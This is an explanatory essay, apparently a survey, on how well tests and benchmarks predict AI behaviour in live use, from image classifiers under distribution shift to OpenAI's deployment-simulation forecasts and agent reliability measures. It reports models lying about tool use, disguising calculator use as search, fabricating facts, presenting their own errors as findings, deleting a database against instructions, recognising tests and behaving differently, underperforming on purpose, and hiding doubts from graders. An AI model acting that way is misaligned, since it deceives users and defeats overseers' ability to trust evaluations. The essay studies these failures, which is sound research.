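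Wrong labels in the training data can even reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks classified coloured digits, and colour predicted the answer better in training than in the new conditions. When few labels were wrong, networks that did better on the familiar distribution also did better on the new one, but when many were wrong, those that did better on the familiar distribution did worse on the new one. In a second experiment with satellite images, the usual trend returned when training stopped before the networks had fitted every wrong label.

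A strong overall trend can also hide groups of images that show the opposite trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 networks on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the networks, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new X-rays was 0.86. But a search program found a group of 55,000 of the 71,433 new X-rays for which the correlation was −0.60, so networks that were more accurate on familiar X-rays tended to be less accurate on this group. Patients with disorders of the lining around the lungs were more common in this group. In photographs from wildlife cameras, a similar group included infrared images and images of partly hidden animals.

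A program that searches for images with a negative correlation might find one by chance. To check for this, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on networks not used in the search, though they used the same images. Random groups of images kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that networks misclassified most often had a weak one, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. The program's groups varied a lot in size. In a test on sketches of objects, the program found a clearly negative correlation for only about 6% of the images.

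*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a network relies on misleading clues, and finds that most leading benchmarks don't meet them. On this view, the lines are straight partly because the benchmarks' shifts are mild. That seems right for benchmarks meant to expose reliance on such clues, but the lines are still useful to engineers who expect mild shifts.

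A language model's success on one unfamiliar test set is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to judge how two sentences are logically related. They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on seven others at many points during training. A model that improves on the original task tends to improve on the others too, so they subtracted the part of each score that the original-task score predicted and compared the remainders. The remainders rose and fell together for some pairs of test sets and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in another model.

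After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a second and 49.7% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment covers only one task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, but it is a good reason to use several shifted test sets instead of one.

Some methods estimate accuracy in new conditions without any labels. Baek and colleagues noticed that when accuracies lie on a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other lies on the same line. Engineers can measure agreement without labels, so they can use it to find a and b. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), this works almost perfectly when there are no misleading clues. When there are, networks agree more often than their accuracy would suggest, presumably because they make the same mistakes, and the estimate is too high. A newer method, *ALSA* (2025), was the only one in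 its paper's comparison to keep its average error below ten percentage points on every dataset. The paper acknowledges that no method can be right under all conditions. Even an error of two or three points would be larger than the road-sign network's failure rate of 1.2%.

### Accepting a network only if new data pass a check

Klivans and colleagues let the algorithm refuse to answer instead. In testable learning with distribution shift, it receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from use. It either rejects, or accepts and returns a classifier, and it must meet two conditions with high probability:

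1. If it accepts, the classifier's failure rate in use is at most ε.
2. If the inputs in use have the same distribution as those in training, it accepts.

The second condition rules out an algorithm that always rejects. Neither condition assumes anything about the distribution in use.

One check is to look for new inputs on which the candidates that fit the training examples could disagree. Suppose a straight line separates inputs with different right answers, and the training examples fix its position to within a narrow strip. Every line that fits the examples gives the same answers outside the strip. If only 0.5% of the inputs in use fall inside the strip, the chosen line is wrong on at most 0.5% of all inputs in use. The algorithm rejects if many fall inside it.

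This check can need exponentially many samples when the boundary may lie far from the centre of the data, so Klivans and colleagues also compare moments, which are averages of products of input values. For many simple kinds of classifier, the output lies between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution. The squared gap between them is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If enough moments are nearly the same in use, the gap stays small there too, and a classifier that fits the training data also works on the new data.

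The amount of computation rises steeply as the products include more values. For 2,700 colour values, products of up to two values give about 3.6 million averages to compare, and products of up to four give about 2.2 trillion. Klivans and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of classifier, any such algorithm takes exponential time.

They also proved that unlabelled data alone can't determine the guaranteed failure rate. Let λ be the lowest sum of training error and error in use that any single classifier of the chosen kind can achieve. If a new law changed the meaning of a sign, no classifier could be right both before and after, so λ would be above zero. The guaranteed failure rate rises with λ, whatever the algorithm, and measuring λ requires labelled inputs from use.

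*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. The algorithms apply to networks that return a number instead of a category, and they require a training distribution that rarely produces extreme values. For some networks with one hidden layer, the running time grows moderately with the number of inputs, but the bounds for deeper networks grow very fast.

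Their algorithm also certifies only a function it has learned itself, so it can't be used to certify a road-sign network that a company has already trained. It may also reject harmless changes, because acceptance is guaranteed only when the two distributions are the same. A company can still monitor simple averages of its incoming photographs and raise an alarm when they change, but without the theorem, the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee any limit on the failure rate.

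### Modelling the operating domain

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for data that are complete and representative. Complete data cover the whole operating domain, to the extent that the data requirements specify. In representative data, key characteristics are distributed much as they are in use. A covering array might be complete without being representative, and a random sample of recordings might be representative but still miss a rare combination.

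*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, September 2026) proposes meeting both requirements by describing the operating domain as a probability distribution before testing. For an automatic train, engineers divide the domain into classes, such as a short, sharply curved piece of track on an urban line. They state how common each kind of line and each degree of curvature is, and add a rule for how the two are related, such as that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities, so the engineers don't have to supply one for every combination. Testers then draw classes at random and turn each into a concrete test, for example in a simulator.

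The number of tests follows from the claim. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p₁ the lower rate that the engineers expect. To limit the probability of rejecting a network with rate p₁ to α, and of accepting one with rate p₀ to β, they need about

n = (z_α √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + z_β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The values z_α and z_β come from the bell curve, and are 1.645 for 5% and 1.282 for 10%. With these error probabilities, if the road-sign company needs a rate below 0.5% and expects 0.25%, it needs about 4,760 photographs. If a train may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in a million cases, and the engineers expect half that rate, they need about 24 million tests. Wiesbrock therefore recommends combining the method with simulation, which again raises the question of whether simulated scenes resemble real ones.

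A system can meet an overall limit on failures while failing much more often for one group of people, just as it can for one kind of road sign. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a system may overlook at most one person in 100 million. It overlooks one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the groups are equally large, the average just about meets the requirement, although the system fails dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Applying the limit to each group separately multiplies the number of tests needed.

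Companies can also use the model to reweight old test results, provided every class that matters contains some test data. The accuracy of the result depends on how the classes are defined, and Wiesbrock recommends dividing them until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each class. If the engineers achieve this, mistakes in the class probabilities can change the estimate by at most the total variation distance times the difference between the highest and lowest class failure rates. With a distance of 0.02 and rates from 1% to 20%, the error is at most 0.38 percentage points.

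Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly divide a realistic domain this finely, but argues that any approximation is better than none. However, if the test recordings already have nearly the right mixture, reweighting them with badly guessed frequencies makes the estimate worse. The railway model is also still rough. It uses equal probabilities where data are lacking, and its cars don't slow down as they approach a crossing. Wiesbrock next plans to try the method in detail on a concrete AI system.

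## How well test results have predicted behaviour in live use

Developers can check afterwards whether a test resembled live use closely enough. They write down a forecast based on the test, release the model, measure the same behaviour in use and compare the two numbers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for several of OpenAI's language models. Their method, deployment simulation, has four steps:

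1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds using a language model with fixed grading instructions.
4. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the rates.

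The study randomly sampled conversations, as the road-sign engineers did with recordings. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and reconstructed forecasts for earlier models after the fact.

Across these launches, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary published in June. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

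| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for it was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The simulation also predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled.

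The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. The results therefore couldn't have influenced the forecasts, but not all the forecasts in the table predate the release.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

OpenAI's usual safety tests include challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The failure rate on these prompts is a poor estimate of the rate in use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the challenging prompts for that category but in 0.039% of replies to users. The tests might still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one.

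The challenging prompts predicted changes in live use poorly. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases and the challenging prompts in seven, about as many as a coin toss would. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so they couldn't indicate a change.

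The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers turned challenging-prompt results into rates by fitting a line for each category to only three earlier models. They also corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, which raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The p-value was 0.13 with the forecasts filed before release.

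Overall, the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score on the registered measure was slightly worse. The published rates imply a median error for GPT-5.4 of a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, this comparison includes only behaviours for which "no change" was a bad forecast, and nobody knows in advance which those will be. The simulation's advantage is that it can give warning of a change, as it did when lying about tools became three times as common.

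An automated search of simulated replies might also reveal behaviour that nobody has thought to count. Such a search would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But the researchers ran the search after the release, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

### Imperfect simulation and changed prompts

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate these causes, the researchers reran the simulation after release, this time using conversations with the new model.

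Suppose the original forecast is 10 per 100,000, the repeated simulation gives 20, and the rate in use is 60. Only the prompts differ between the two simulations, so changed prompts account for a factor of 2. The repeated simulation and real use have the same mixture of prompts, so imperfect simulation accounts for the remaining factor of 3. Together, the two errors make the forecast one sixth of the real rate. If one error made the forecast too high and the other made it too low, they would partly cancel.

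For GPT-5.4, imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation was imperfect mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Their results suggest that later forecasts could be much better, but the researchers haven't yet published new outcomes to confirm this.

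The small effect of changed prompts is encouraging, given how little can be proved about a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. But these models were all similar chat assistants released a few months apart, and a model with new abilities might attract users with quite different requests. The study's rates also don't cover business customers, conversations with attached files, or programs that use the models directly.

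Agents are harder to simulate than chat assistants because their actions can affect live systems. An untested coding agent can't safely repeat past work on those systems, and the files it would need may have changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI employees. A third model was then shown a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. A model better at telling them apart might still find differences that this one missed.

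### Public conversations and rare behaviour

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with three of the models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat correctly picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful for finding large differences between models, but too unreliable for choosing between similar ones.

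Neither source reveals very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the lowest detectable rate at about one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate such risks.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model responds to a request in a test as it would to the same request in use. A model that can tell tests from real use might behave differently in each. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it takes to be real and never on those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test inputs as tests and mistakes 5% of real inputs for tests, its failure rate is 0.01% in the test and 0.95% in use. A larger test would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.01%.

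Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in live use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it detects that it is in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They gave a separate copy of the model complete records and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also counted how often the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested for safety, and how often it considered what its overseers wanted or might notice.

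| Source of records | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

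The model could easily spot conventional tests from cues such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with homework. It labelled real and simulated conversations as tests at similar rates, which is good evidence that replaying conversations removes the obvious cues. This doesn't prove that no model could tell the two apart, because this model had to look for tests in general, not for replaced replies.

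Independent researchers also found that models can recognise tests, though less reliably. They usually report the probability that a model gives a random test record a higher "this is a test" score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues report that Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. In Li and colleagues' own study of 12 models, values ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored highest among that company's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models instead of asking them. A simple classifier trained on this activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a value above 0.7 for each model.

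Li and colleagues also found a problem with replayed conversations. Every model they asked, whichever company made it, rated records written by Claude models as more like real use. Replacing the last few messages with new ones did not remove the difference, because the earlier messages kept their original style. This probably mattered little for OpenAI, which replayed conversations with its own closely related models. It could matter more for a company that uses WildChat, where the earlier replies come from much older OpenAI models.

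The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that models' mentions of being tested have limited effect on what they do. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognition did change safety-related behaviour. In Williams and colleagues' tests for cheating, an automated monitor scored how much reasoning about oversight influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average score was 73 out of 100, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. The effect evidently depends on the model and the test, so a developer who relies on a conventional safety test needs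 to measure it for their own model on that test.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Benchmarks are often the only evidence buyers of AI systems have of how well a model will do their work. Epoch AI, a research group, compared models' scores on its index, which combines many benchmarks, with their results on tasks from its staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

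*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, the work of the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. This doesn't mean that they could take over 65% of the work, because the unmet criteria may be the hard ones and a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A benchmark question with a fixed answer would be unlikely to reveal a mistake like that.

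Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that these two models were also close on the index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Despite their similar overall scores, Astra was ahead on the mathematics benchmarks and Fable was ahead on the software benchmarks.

One pair of models isn't enough to show how well the index ranks models for useful work, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best model is good enough to do a job unaided. The index may rank models well over a wide range of ability but fail to separate models of similar ability, as with the image classifiers whose accuracies lay on a line. The work tasks are much closer to live use than multiple-choice questions are, but they are still a test, from a single employer with particular standards. Nobody has compared the scores with what happened when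 the models did the job unsupervised.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An average score also leaves out how failures are distributed. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while a second agent has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but users can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, while they can never fully rely on the second.

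Researchers at Princeton University developed twelve measures to capture such differences. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes results for 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, and the later conference paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, covers 15 models. The measures fall into four groups:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost.
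- Robustness is how much accuracy survives reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

To measure consistency of results, they run each task five times, find the share p of successes, and average (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent scores 1 if it either always succeeds or always fails on each task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score 0.36 with unlimited runs, but about 0.49 on average with five, because luck makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. The measure therefore somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents.

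Agents scored low on consistency. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with faulty tools, but many were sensitive to harmless rewording. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately on average, but on one of the two benchmarks they were no better than older models at telling their successes from their failures. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

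The results come from 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with one way of connecting the model to its tools for each set. The customer-service benchmark had 50 tasks, but the researchers excluded 24 with errors. Wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were rightly confident.

Rabanser and colleagues began with failures in live use, including a coding assistant that deleted a company's database despite instructions not to. Their study gives good reasons to doubt that accuracy alone predicts dependable behaviour. It doesn't yet show that their twelve reliability measures predict it, because they did not test whether agents with better scores cause fewer such failures.

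### Private data and shared graders

Of these studies, only OpenAI's compares forecasts with a model's behaviour in live use, and OpenAI held the conversation data, ran the grader and calculated the results. Registering the forecasts publicly limits OpenAI's freedom to change them or choose a favourable comparison later, but it doesn't let outsiders check the counts. Outsiders can use WildChat to make their own forecasts, but they need OpenAI's figures to test them.

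The forecasts and the outcomes also came from the same grader, so its mistakes can cancel. If it misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate and may agree perfectly. False alarms can also hide changes. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful and the grader also flags 90 harmless ones. If the harmful replies triple to 30, the measured rate rises only from 100 to 120, and a forecast of no change looks very accurate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier safety reports, but even a tiny share of false alarms matters when the behaviour is this rare.

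Some behaviours are visible only in the model's written reasoning. For example, the researchers count a fabricated fact when the reasoning indicates that a claim is untrue but the reply presents it as true. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would score better in both the simulation and live use without becoming more honest. Outside auditors usually can't see this reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the grader in the WildChat experiment, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.
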